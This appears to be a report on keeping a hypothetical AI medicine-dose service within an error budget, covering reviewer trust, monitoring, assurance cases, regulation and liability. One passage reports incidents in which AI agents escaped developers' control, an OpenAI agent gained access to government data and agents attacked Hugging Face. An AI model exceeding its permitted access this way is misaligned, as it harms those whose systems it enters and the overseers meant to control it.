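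*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which veterinary radiologists did worse when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, because they rarely changed their minds. In the paper's own experiment with 50 pharmacists, trust fell more when the AI wrongly challenged a decision the pharmacist had already made than when its wrong advice was visible from the start. Pharmacists may therefore learn to ignore a check that often interrupts them without good reason.

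Showing the source passage can help reviewers or mislead them. When the AI in the skin-disease study was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9 per cent of the time if they thought a passage supported it and 34.0 per cent if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a passage seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. These case counts are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the quality of the passages at random. Still, the results suggest that physicians may take a passage on the right disease or drug as proof even when it doesn't establish the answer.

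Adding known errors to the reviewer's work lets an operator measure the detection rate while the service is running. Airport security systems do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the operator of the dose service mixed in 200 drafts known to be dangerous and the pharmacists caught 140, the detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 76 per cent. As in a test of a grader, the known errors must resemble the model's real mistakes. The software must also stop any planted errors that the pharmacists miss from reaching users.

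Planted errors may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary images, with feedback on the planted ones, helped the students find more of the real targets without significantly more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting tenfold overdoses might therefore do little to help reviewers detect omitted warnings. At the first experiment's ratio of 50 to 250, the dose service would need 200,000 planted drafts a year, which would take another 10,000 hours to read. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

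### When the only reviewer is the user

Without a pharmacist, only the user is left to catch an error. The error budget already assumes that users notice 20 per cent of dangerous errors, so the operator can't count their vigilance again as a safeguard. The trials of professionals are also a poor guide to what users will notice, because the physicians who resisted wrong advice had already reached the right answer themselves.

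Visible sources may increase trust without leading anyone to check them. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even randomly chosen citations raised non-experts' reported trust in AI answers. That research did not measure whether people followed the answers. A short passage giving the dose for the child's weight might still help a parent spot a wrong number, if the parent reads it and it comes from the right leaflet.

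A standard disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes; check with a pharmacist", appears on every answer, so it doesn't help users tell a dangerous answer from a sound one. None of these trials tested such a disclaimer on members of the public. The closest equivalent is the benchmark accuracy shown to physicians in the traffic-light trial, but its effect can't be separated from that of the case-by-case warnings.

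A disclaimer could do net harm if it discouraged users equally from acting on right and wrong answers. Suppose it reduced the share of users who act on an unnoticed error from 50 to 40 per cent. With 50 dangerous errors a year, this would prevent 0.2 serious injuries. If it also led 100,000 users to disregard a sound answer, and they behaved like users whom the service had refused to answer, it would cause about ten serious injuries. The net harm would be smaller if most of them rang a pharmacist instead of guessing.

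The operator could measure these effects with a variant of the trial suggested earlier, in which parents say what dose they would give. Each parent would see an answer that states a right or wrong dose, with a passage that supports it, a passage that merely mentions the medicine, or no passage, and with or without a disclaimer, all chosen at random. Parents would also say whether they would ring a pharmacist first. Chanda and colleagues recommend a similar experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately, to find out whether apparent support itself makes people rely on wrong advice.

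## Keeping to the error budget in service

A test before launch covers one version of a service and one mix of questions. Both change after launch, so the operator has to keep checking that the service stays within its error budget. Companies that run large websites already do this for outages. Their methods only partly work for wrong answers, mainly because an operator seldom knows when the service has given one.

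### How websites use error budgets

*Site reliability engineering* is a discipline that Google developed for running online services. It starts with an *indicator*, which is a measurement such as the share of requests that succeed. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines an *objective* (SLO) as a target value or range for that measurement. The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective allows. If the objective is 99.9 per cent, then 0.1 per cent of requests may fail. Over 30 days, that is equivalent to a complete outage of

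0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes.

The *burn rate* is how fast a service uses up its budget. At a burn rate of 1, a 30-day budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling out an engineer if a service uses 2 per cent of its budget in an hour (a burn rate of 14.4) or 5 per cent in six hours (a burn rate of 6). If it uses 10 per cent over three days, the response can wait until the next working day.

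The budget also settles a dispute between a company's product developers, who want to release new features quickly, and its reliability engineers, who are wary because any change can break something. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, developers may keep releasing as long as some of the budget remains. If failures use it up, releases stop while staff make the service more reliable.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an online game. If the game has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Any single incident that uses more than 20 per cent of the budget requires a written investigation. Halting changes is a sensible response to outages because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70 per cent of outages at Google.

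### When the failure is a wrong answer

The error budget for the hypothetical dose service allows 50 dangerous answers a year, or about four every four weeks. One dangerous answer uses about a quarter of the four-week budget, so each would need its own investigation under Thurgood's rule. Investigating each one seems right for errors that could kill someone, but the operator has to find them first.

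Bajaj points out that standard monitoring checks whether a system responds and how quickly, but not the quality of the response. A failed request produces an error code within seconds, but the dose service returns a wrong dose as promptly as a right one, and the wrong dose reads just as well. The service could go a whole year without a failed request while giving thousands of dangerous answers.

An operator also can't trade injuries for faster releases the way it can trade minutes of downtime. Google aims to exceed an availability target only slightly, because further reliability would take time and money away from new features. But if the dose service gave 20 dangerous answers one year, the unused 30 in its budget wouldn't entitle the operator to release a poorly tested model, because the budget is only an upper limit.

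Every operator accepts some rate of harm by running its service, though some people will object to any budget for injuries. Without a stated budget, an operator accepts whatever rate its service happens to have, and nobody can tell when that rate has become too high. Delaying a release can also cause harm. If a new version would cut dangerous errors from 50 to 25 a year, each month of delay allows about two errors that it would have prevented.

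Stopping releases is also the wrong remedy if the current version is making the errors, because it keeps that version in use. The operator would have to restore an earlier version, withhold more answers or close part of the service. Google makes a similar distinction for a contacts application. Google would repair missing profile pictures quickly, but it considers it appropriate to take the whole service down if the application shows one user's private contacts to another.

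Closing the dose service would itself cause harm. If its users behaved like those whose questions it refuses, closing it for a week would lead to about two serious injuries, roughly the number that 100 dangerous errors would cause. It would usually be better for the operator to stop answering questions about the affected medicines and refer people who ask them to a pharmacist.

### What a random audit would find

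Fifty dangerous errors a year is about one a week, among some 19,000 answers. Suppose pharmacists check a random sample of 1,000 answers a month, which takes them about 50 hours. They check 12,000 answers a year, so they can expect to find

12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.6

dangerous errors a year, or one every 20 months. There is a 55 per cent chance that they find none in a given year. Even then, the upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 1 in 4,000, five times the permitted rate. It would take five years of clean audits to match the evidence from a pre-launch test of 60,000 questions, and the service would have changed many times by then.

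The audit is also slow to detect deterioration. If dangerous errors rose tenfold, to 500 a year, the pharmacists would still find only one every two months on average, and the service would give about 83 dangerous answers in that time.

### Other ways to find errors

*Targeted sampling* finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose half of the dangerous errors come from the 2 per cent of questions that the operator considers risky, such as those about methotrexate. If pharmacists spend half of their audit on these questions, they can expect to find nearly eight dangerous errors a year instead of 0.6. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator has to weight the count, as in importance sampling. Targeting also does little to find kinds of error that nobody anticipated. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend continuing to check some answers at random, because an operator who stops checking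 answers that are usually right won't notice if they get worse.

*Seeded test questions* are questions with known answers that the operator sends through the live service alongside real ones. Google suggests similar artificial traffic for services that get too few requests to give a clear signal. If the right answer is a number, software can grade thousands of replies a day. But artificial requests cover only a small part of what users do, and Google warns that successful ones can hide a problem that affects real users. If nine in ten questions were artificial and all got sound answers, a rise in the error rate for real users would look only a tenth as large in the combined rate. The operator should therefore count the two separately. It should also replace the seeded questions regularly, in case developers start adjusting the service to pass them.

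*User reports* cost little, but they mostly concern errors that users can recognise. The dose service's budget assumes that users notice only 20 per cent of dangerous errors, or 10 of the 50. If 1 in 10 of those users reported the error, the operator would receive one report a year. Someone who became ill might not connect the illness with the answer.

Surveys can reach people who never complain. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Half of Koreans who changed medication on AI advice suffered side effects* reports a survey by South Korea's consumer agency of 500 adults who had used AI to buy or take medicines or supplements. Of these, 110 had stopped or changed a medicine because of AI information without consulting a professional, and 56 of the 110 reported ill effects. The effects are self-reported, and the article gives no comparison with people who changed a medicine for other reasons. Some of the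 56 may have received correct information and still had side effects, so the survey is a reason to investigate further but doesn't give an error rate.

*Near misses* are dangerous drafts that a safeguard stopped. They are far more common than the errors that reach users, so a change in their number shows up sooner. If the model writes 10,000 dangerous drafts a year and the safeguards stop all but 50, there are about 191 near misses a week. But the count depends on the safeguards as well as the model. A fall from 191 to 96 could mean that the model has improved, or that the safeguards now miss half of the dangerous drafts and about 96 a week are reaching users instead of about one.

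### Telling a real rise from chance

The weekly error count varies by chance, and a *control chart* helps to distinguish this variation from a real change. The operator plots the count each week and usually sets limits three standard deviations above and below its normal level. Suppose the service answers 5,000 difficult seeded questions a week and usually gets 100 wrong. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so a week with more than 130 or fewer than 70 errors calls for an investigation. Reusing the same questions makes the count vary less, so the operator should then base the limits on past results.

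This chart is slow to detect a small, lasting rise. If the weekly average rose from 100 to 110 errors, the chart would typically take eight or nine months to show a week above 130. A *cumulative sum chart* is quicker because it adds up small excesses. The operator might add each week's excess over 105 to a running total, subtract any shortfall, and never let the total fall below zero. With an average of 110 errors, the total grows by about five a week and passes an alarm limit of 50 in about ten weeks.

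Neither chart works well for the random audit, where only 0.05 dangerous errors are expected a month. Three standard deviations above that is 0.72, so a single error would set off the alarm, even though a service that exactly meets its budget produces one every 20 months on average.

A *sequential test* suits rare errors better. After each checked answer, it compares how likely the results so far would be under two error rates, such as the permitted 1 in 20,000 and a rate ten times as high. Each dangerous error multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about ten, and each sound answer reduces them slightly. If the operator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing the higher rate, the test triggers an alarm when the odds reach 19 to 1. Two dangerous errors within about 3,700 answers are enough to trigger it. After about 6,500 answers without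 a dangerous error, the operator can accept the lower rate. Unlike with the fixed tests used before launch, the operator can look at the results as often as it likes, because the thresholds allow for repeated looks.

The test still can't make up for a small sample. If dangerous errors occurred at ten times the permitted rate, an audit of 1,000 answers a month would typically need four months to find two of them, and by then the service would have made more than 160. The seeded questions and near misses therefore have to provide the early warning.

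### Six weeks of faulty answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three technical faults that degraded the answers of its language model, Claude, in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for one version, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August.

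Follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users received many bad answers while others noticed nothing. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third fault could make the software discard the most probable next word, which might be the correct number in an answer about a dose.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day. Anthropic began correcting the routing on 4 September and had corrected it on the last affected platform by 18 September. The company has since promised to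 run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Anthropic didn't report how many answers were wrong, so nobody can calculate how much harm the faults did. But even the initial misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent could be serious for the dose service. If 1 in 100 of the misrouted questions got a dangerous answer, the service would make about 80 extra dangerous errors a year, for a total of 130. The random audit would find a dangerous error about every eight months.

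### When to test again

The servers, rather than the model, had changed. Samani and Atkeson advise making a new estimate of reliability after each change, including a move to a different machine. The dose service might use these rules:

| Change | How the operator finds out | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The operator chooses it, or the supplier announces it | The whole service |
| New instructions to the model | The operator writes them | The whole service |
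| New or revised reference texts | The publisher issues a new edition | Questions about the affected medicines, and a sample of the others |
| New group of users | The ages, languages or medicines in the questions shift | The new mix of questions |
| Unannounced change by a supplier | A control chart gives an alarm | Whatever part the investigation points to |

Full tests are expensive, so an operator will be tempted to call a change minor to avoid one. The operator can guard against this by deciding beforehand which changes need a full test.

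Website engineers often release a change to a small share of users first, which limits the damage from a severe fault. A fault that made every answer from the dose service dangerous would use up the year's error budget in about 26 minutes if all users had the new version, but would take nearly two days if only 1 per cent had it. A trial of this size is much less useful for detecting rare errors. One per cent of users ask about 190 questions a week, so even a version with 100 times the permitted error rate would give only about one dangerous answer a week.

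### Failures that set off no alarm

Bajaj classified 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems and found that 19 (53 per cent) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alarm went off and someone discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The silent failures included 8 of the 13 failures of safety or legal compliance, but none of the four infrastructure failures, such as outages.

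The 53 per cent is a weak estimate of how often AI failures are silent in general. The sample contains only incidents that became public, so it misses failures that nobody noticed and most of those that an alarm caught before they did harm. Bajaj assigned the labels alone. A second person checked 20 incidents, but only for the type of failure and not for whether it was silent. Five of the silent cases were failures of the measuring system itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share falls to 14 out of 31, or 45 per cent. The sample also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999 and is not AI in the usual sense.

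Outsiders sometimes find errors that the operator has missed. Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reports that Google removed some AI summaries from its search results after a *Guardian* investigation. The summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex, so people with abnormal results could have thought they were healthy. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), Google removed the summaries only for the specific phrases that had been flagged. Blocking one wording may leave the same error in place for people who phrase the question differently.

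### Reporting incidents to others

In aviation and medicine, organisations can learn from failures found elsewhere. Governments investigate serious aircraft incidents as well as accidents. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can also report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional breach reported within ten days. In Britain, the Yellow Card scheme has collected reports of suspected side effects from medicines since 1964. Many events go unreported, so the reports can't be used to measure how often something happens, but they can reveal a pattern that no single airline or doctor would have noticed.

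Wrong answers from chatbots have no comparable system. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a paper in *Nature Health* on why harmful health advice from chatbots often leaves no trace. The researchers cite a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to reduce the chloride in his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors couldn't see what ChatGPT had told him. According to *Учени сигнализират* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the researchers say users have nowhere to report such advice. They want companies to give people access to their own health conversations, and they propose a system for flagging, reporting and investigating bad advice.

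Governments paid more attention to AI incidents in late 2026, but mostly to security breaches and AI agents that escaped their developers' control. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explained in September that US law had no general requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. In October a White House working group called reporting security incidents a duty, though UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

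Australia agreed in November to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents after an OpenAI agent gained access to government data in June. OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

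Measures aimed at rogue agents would do little for a parent who was told the wrong dose of paracetamol. The operator of the dose service could fill part of the gap itself by storing each answer with a reference number, the version of the service and the passages the model used. If a doctor later asked about an answer, the operator could find out what the service had said and who else had received the same advice.

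## Assurance cases and what regulators require

The operator of the hypothetical dose service has to explain, in a form that other people can check, why a clean test, a set of safeguards and a monthly audit are enough to show that the service is fit for the public. Engineers in several dangerous industries write such an explanation as an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the claim is about safety, they call it a *safety case*.

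### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case states its conclusion first. The writers then break the conclusion into smaller statements until each is specific enough for a document or a set of results to support it. The main parts are:

- A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the confidence filter withholds 90 per cent of dangerous drafts".
- *Evidence* is the material behind a claim, such as pharmacists' grades for a sample of drafts.
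- An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the sample was random and the pharmacists didn't know which drafts the filter had withheld.
- *Context* fixes the meaning of the claim, such as which version of the service it covers and what counts as dangerous.
- An *assumption* is something the writers take to be true without showing it, such as that the reference texts are correct.

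*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is the most common way to draw an assurance case, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). A claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, an argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and an item of evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Arrows link each goal to its support and its context. A hollow diamond marks a goal as undeveloped, meaning it has no support yet. Adelard, which makes software for writing these cases, gives "argue by considering safety of subsystems" as an example of a strategy.

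*Claims-arguments-evidence* (CAE) is another notation, named after its three parts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes claim trees, a simplified version of GSN.

A diagram of an assurance case makes unsupported claims easier to spot, but the argument may still be poor. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, defines the vocabulary and top-level structure. According to iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), it doesn't prescribe a notation or set requirements for the quality of the content.

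In Britain, offshore oil and gas installations and nuclear sites need safety cases. Carmakers that follow ISO 26262 must also write one, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around them. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

### A case for the dose service

The top claim for the dose service might be the earlier reliability claim that version 3.2 gives a dangerous answer to fewer than 1 in 20,000 typed questions from members of the public in Great Britain. The claim's details, such as the definition of a dangerous error, become its context. All the figures below are assumed.

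As in the earlier example, the confidence filter withholds 9,000 of the model's 10,000 dangerous drafts a year, along with 198,000 others. Pharmacists look up the dose themselves and answer those 207,000 questions. The remaining drafts go through two checks, a dose rule and a comparison with the reference texts, which rarely flag a sound draft.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
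|---|---|---|
| Test: the whole service met the limit before launch | 75,000 representative questions with no dangerous error found, by a grader that catches 80 per cent of them | Real users may ask different questions |
| Abstention: the filter withholds 90 per cent of dangerous drafts | Pharmacists' grades for a large random sample of drafts | The model may make new errors with high confidence |
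| Checks: together they miss no more than 2.5 per cent of the dangerous drafts that pass the filter | 120 such drafts, each stopped by at least one check | Both checks use the same reference texts |
| Review: pharmacists give a dangerous answer no more than 1 time in 10,000 | 30,000 of their answers, independently checked, with no dangerous error | Busy pharmacists may start copying the draft |
| Monitoring: the operator would notice within weeks if the error rate rose | Seeded questions, counts of near misses and a random audit of 1,000 answers a month | The audit would find only 0.6 dangerous errors a year if the service used its whole budget |

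The test supports the top claim directly because it covers the whole service, including the pharmacists. Zhao warns that a model's accuracy alone can't establish the reliability of a service that also relies on retrieval, tools or human review.

The claims about abstention, checks and review give a separate estimate. The checks let through 2.5 per cent of 1,000 dangerous drafts, or 25, and the pharmacists make about 21 dangerous errors in 207,000 answers. The total is about 46 a year, just under the budget of 50. The operator can't lower the error rate measured in the test to account for the safeguards, because they were already working during the test.

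Agreement between the two estimates is reassuring only if one could be right when the other is wrong. If the graders used the same outdated reference text throughout, both estimates would be too low.

The monitoring claim is the weakest in the case. The operator can strengthen the other claims before launch by collecting more evidence, but the top claim is about future questions, and the mix of questions or a supplier's software may change. The random audit is too small to quickly detect a rise in errors, and the other signals cover only some kinds of error. The operator should therefore mark the monitoring claim as partly supported and give the top claim an expiry date.

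The top claim also doesn't establish the stricter limit for infants, which is much harder to test. The operator might therefore send all questions about infants to pharmacists and exclude those questions from the claim. This makes the case easier to support, but the operator would then need another case for the pharmacists' advice.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false or why the argument for it might fail. Version 3 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) added ways to show defeaters in the diagram and to argue how confident readers should be in the case.

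Yu and colleagues describe two types of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a counter-argument with its own support. For example, the dose service's budget allows one serious injury a year, so hospital records of six in a month would be strong evidence against the top claim. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. If the operator learned that its developers had adjusted the service to pass the test questions, the clean test result would no longer be much evidence for the claim, even though the operator would have no new evidence of dangerous errors.

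The operator can answer a defeater with evidence, repair the service or narrow the claim. Otherwise, the doubt stays in the case for the assessor to judge. In a related notation called *eliminative argumentation*, confidence grows as the writers remove reasons for doubt. Removing eight of ten doesn't make the claim 80 per cent likely, because some doubts matter more than others and the list may be incomplete.

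Some engineers try to assign probabilities to the argument. If the operator were 95 per cent sure of each of its three claims, about abstention, checks and review, and the doubts were independent, it would be about 86 per cent sure that all three were true. But the doubts may well be linked. For instance, a grader that overlooks omitted warnings would affect the evidence for all three claims.

Even a small doubt about the argument can matter more than the error rate it claims to show. Suppose the operator is 95 per cent sure that the service makes 50 dangerous errors a year. In the other 5 per cent of cases the safeguards don't work, and all 10,000 dangerous drafts reach users. The expected number of dangerous errors is then

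0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 547.5,

or about 11 times the budget. To reduce the second term to 25, the operator would have to be 99.75 per cent sure that the safeguards work. These probabilities are judgments, so they won't settle a dispute between an operator and a sceptic. They do show that a clean test is worth little if there is a real chance that the grader or the question mix was badly wrong.

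Independent assessment is another safeguard. Yu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the developer reviews its own case and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The authority's reviewers need to understand the argument, check its form, look for gaps and then try to defeat it. They often know less about the system than its developers do. They may have to extract the argument from hundreds of pages, and some end up reviewing the presentation instead of the reasoning.

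### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ in an independent role (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

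Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He describes the work as "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He later told the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference that the case had missed obvious risks.

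Critics see this as a general weakness of the method. The people writing an assurance case have to show that a system is safe, often after someone has decided to use it, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. The operator of the dose service could make the Nimrod mistake by treating a year with few reported errors as proof of safety, even though users would report hardly any of the dangerous ones.

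Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written in-house, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases". According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, and rejected the new name. In a 2017 lecture, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

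An assurance case depends on its writers having the right attitude, which makes the method unreliable when they have an interest in the result. Defenders can fairly say that the Nimrod case failed because its writers did the work badly, but QinetiQ's independent role didn't prevent that failure. It might help if the operator decided before the test which results would stop the launch, began the case with a list of ways the service might injure someone, and paid an outside assessor to find defeaters (reasons to doubt the case's argument) rather than to approve the document.

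### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing hundreds of pages is slow, so Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four cases, which covered a car's lane-management system, the part of a self-driving system that predicts the paths of other road users, a painkiller pump and a messaging server. Each model reviewed every case against four criteria, using three styles of prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

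Some of the comments were useful. The pump's safety case contained the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated", but this version gave no evidence or further argument for it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this gap, which a reviewer of a dose-delivery system should catch, and suggested adding pump tests, a hazard analysis or clinical data.

The models' scores were less useful. They rated the cases from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect), and their average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. However, their ratings didn't agree on which cases were better. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. All four models sometimes hallucinated, for example by referring to parts of a case that didn't exist. They also missed some duplicate labels when prompted to list every one.

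Detailed instructions made the reviews much more informative. But Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of flaws to compare the reviews with, and one of the researchers rated them all, so the study can't show what share of serious flaws the models would find. Newer models may do better, but this evidence supports using a model as an extra reader, not as the independent assessor.

### Certificates for individual answers

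An assurance case covers a whole service. Koomullil proposes adding an "Assurance Card" to each answer, with one of four verdicts: certified, partial, residue or abstain. The card would record the evidence for the answer, how current that evidence is and the assumptions behind the verdict. Software could then accept or reject the answer under rules the operator set in advance.

"Residue" means the software has removed the claims it couldn't certify and kept the rest. If the dose service's software certified a dose of ibuprofen but removed an uncertified warning about stomach ulcers, every remaining statement would be correct, but the answer could still injure someone. The operator would have to ensure that the software keeps or removes a dose and its warnings together.

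Koomullil's two worked examples use illustrative values, so they show what a card might look like but don't test how well it would work. He also says that every certificate depends on assumptions, including that a model has correctly determined whether a source supports a claim. An operator would still need an assurance case to justify those assumptions.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use (Better Regulation, *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*). The article sets no maximum error rate. Under *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, the European Commission should encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

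Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't set the thresholds itself.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number. If the dose service declared an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, it could give 1,000 wrong answers a year, and the figure wouldn't show how many were dangerous.

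These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by August 2030 regardless. This rule could give operators a reason to launch early and then call later changes minor.

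Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. Annex III covers systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients, and systems that help judges research and interpret the law. Annex III doesn't cover a chatbot merely because a tenant asks it for an appeal deadline. The dose service would more likely qualify through Annex I, if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

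A general chatbot might answer the same dose question without being high-risk, because a product's legal status depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. The 2026 regulation takes a similar approach to AI built into other products. According to its preamble, a function intended only to assist users isn't a "safety function". The specialised service could therefore face a stricter accuracy duty than a general chatbot that more people consult about medicines.

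### American and English rules for health software

In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device. Congress exempted some *clinical decision support* software in 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
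2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports the decisions of health professionals.
4. It lets them review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

These criteria depend on what the software does and who uses it, not on how often it is wrong. The new guidance replaced a 2022 version (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), which critics had argued added conditions with no basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

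According to the CITI Program's summary of the guidance, decision support for patients and carers generally counts as a device. The dose service would therefore probably be a device when it advised parents, but a version for hospital pharmacists might be exempt.

A pharmacist is better able to spot a wrong dose, but being able to review the basis for an answer doesn't guarantee a good review. Physicians in the skin-disease study by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

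England's NHS comes closer to requiring the kind of argument described above. It has two standards for clinical risk in health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case report. The manufacturer also defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the operator of the dose service could use its error budget as one of them.

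DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the software to assess the risks in its own setting. This matters for the dose service because a safeguard such as "refer the user to a pharmacist" works only where a pharmacist is available. The standards would apply to the service if an NHS body offered it, but they do not cover every health chatbot available in England.

### Liability for a false answer

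Where no rule sets an error limit, a court may still decide later whether the operator took reasonable care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal considered a false statement by the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could pay the normal fare and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

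Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

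Because the decision didn't depend on how often the chatbot was wrong, an operator that stays within its error budget could still be liable for a particular answer. The case has limited weight elsewhere, because it was a small claim about money and doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and someone injured by a wrong dose may not have one.

In a negligence claim over a wrong dose, the operator could cite the tests and safeguards in the service's assurance case as evidence of care. But the injured person could use the same document to show that the operator knew its monitoring was weak and launched anyway. That may tempt operators to leave doubts out, although an omission could look worse if the doubts were later discovered.

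Under product liability law in many legal systems, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but it isn't clear that bad advice counts as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

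The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, but its preamble excludes information as such. A wrong dose from a language model is both information and the output of software, so a court would have to decide whether the directive applies.
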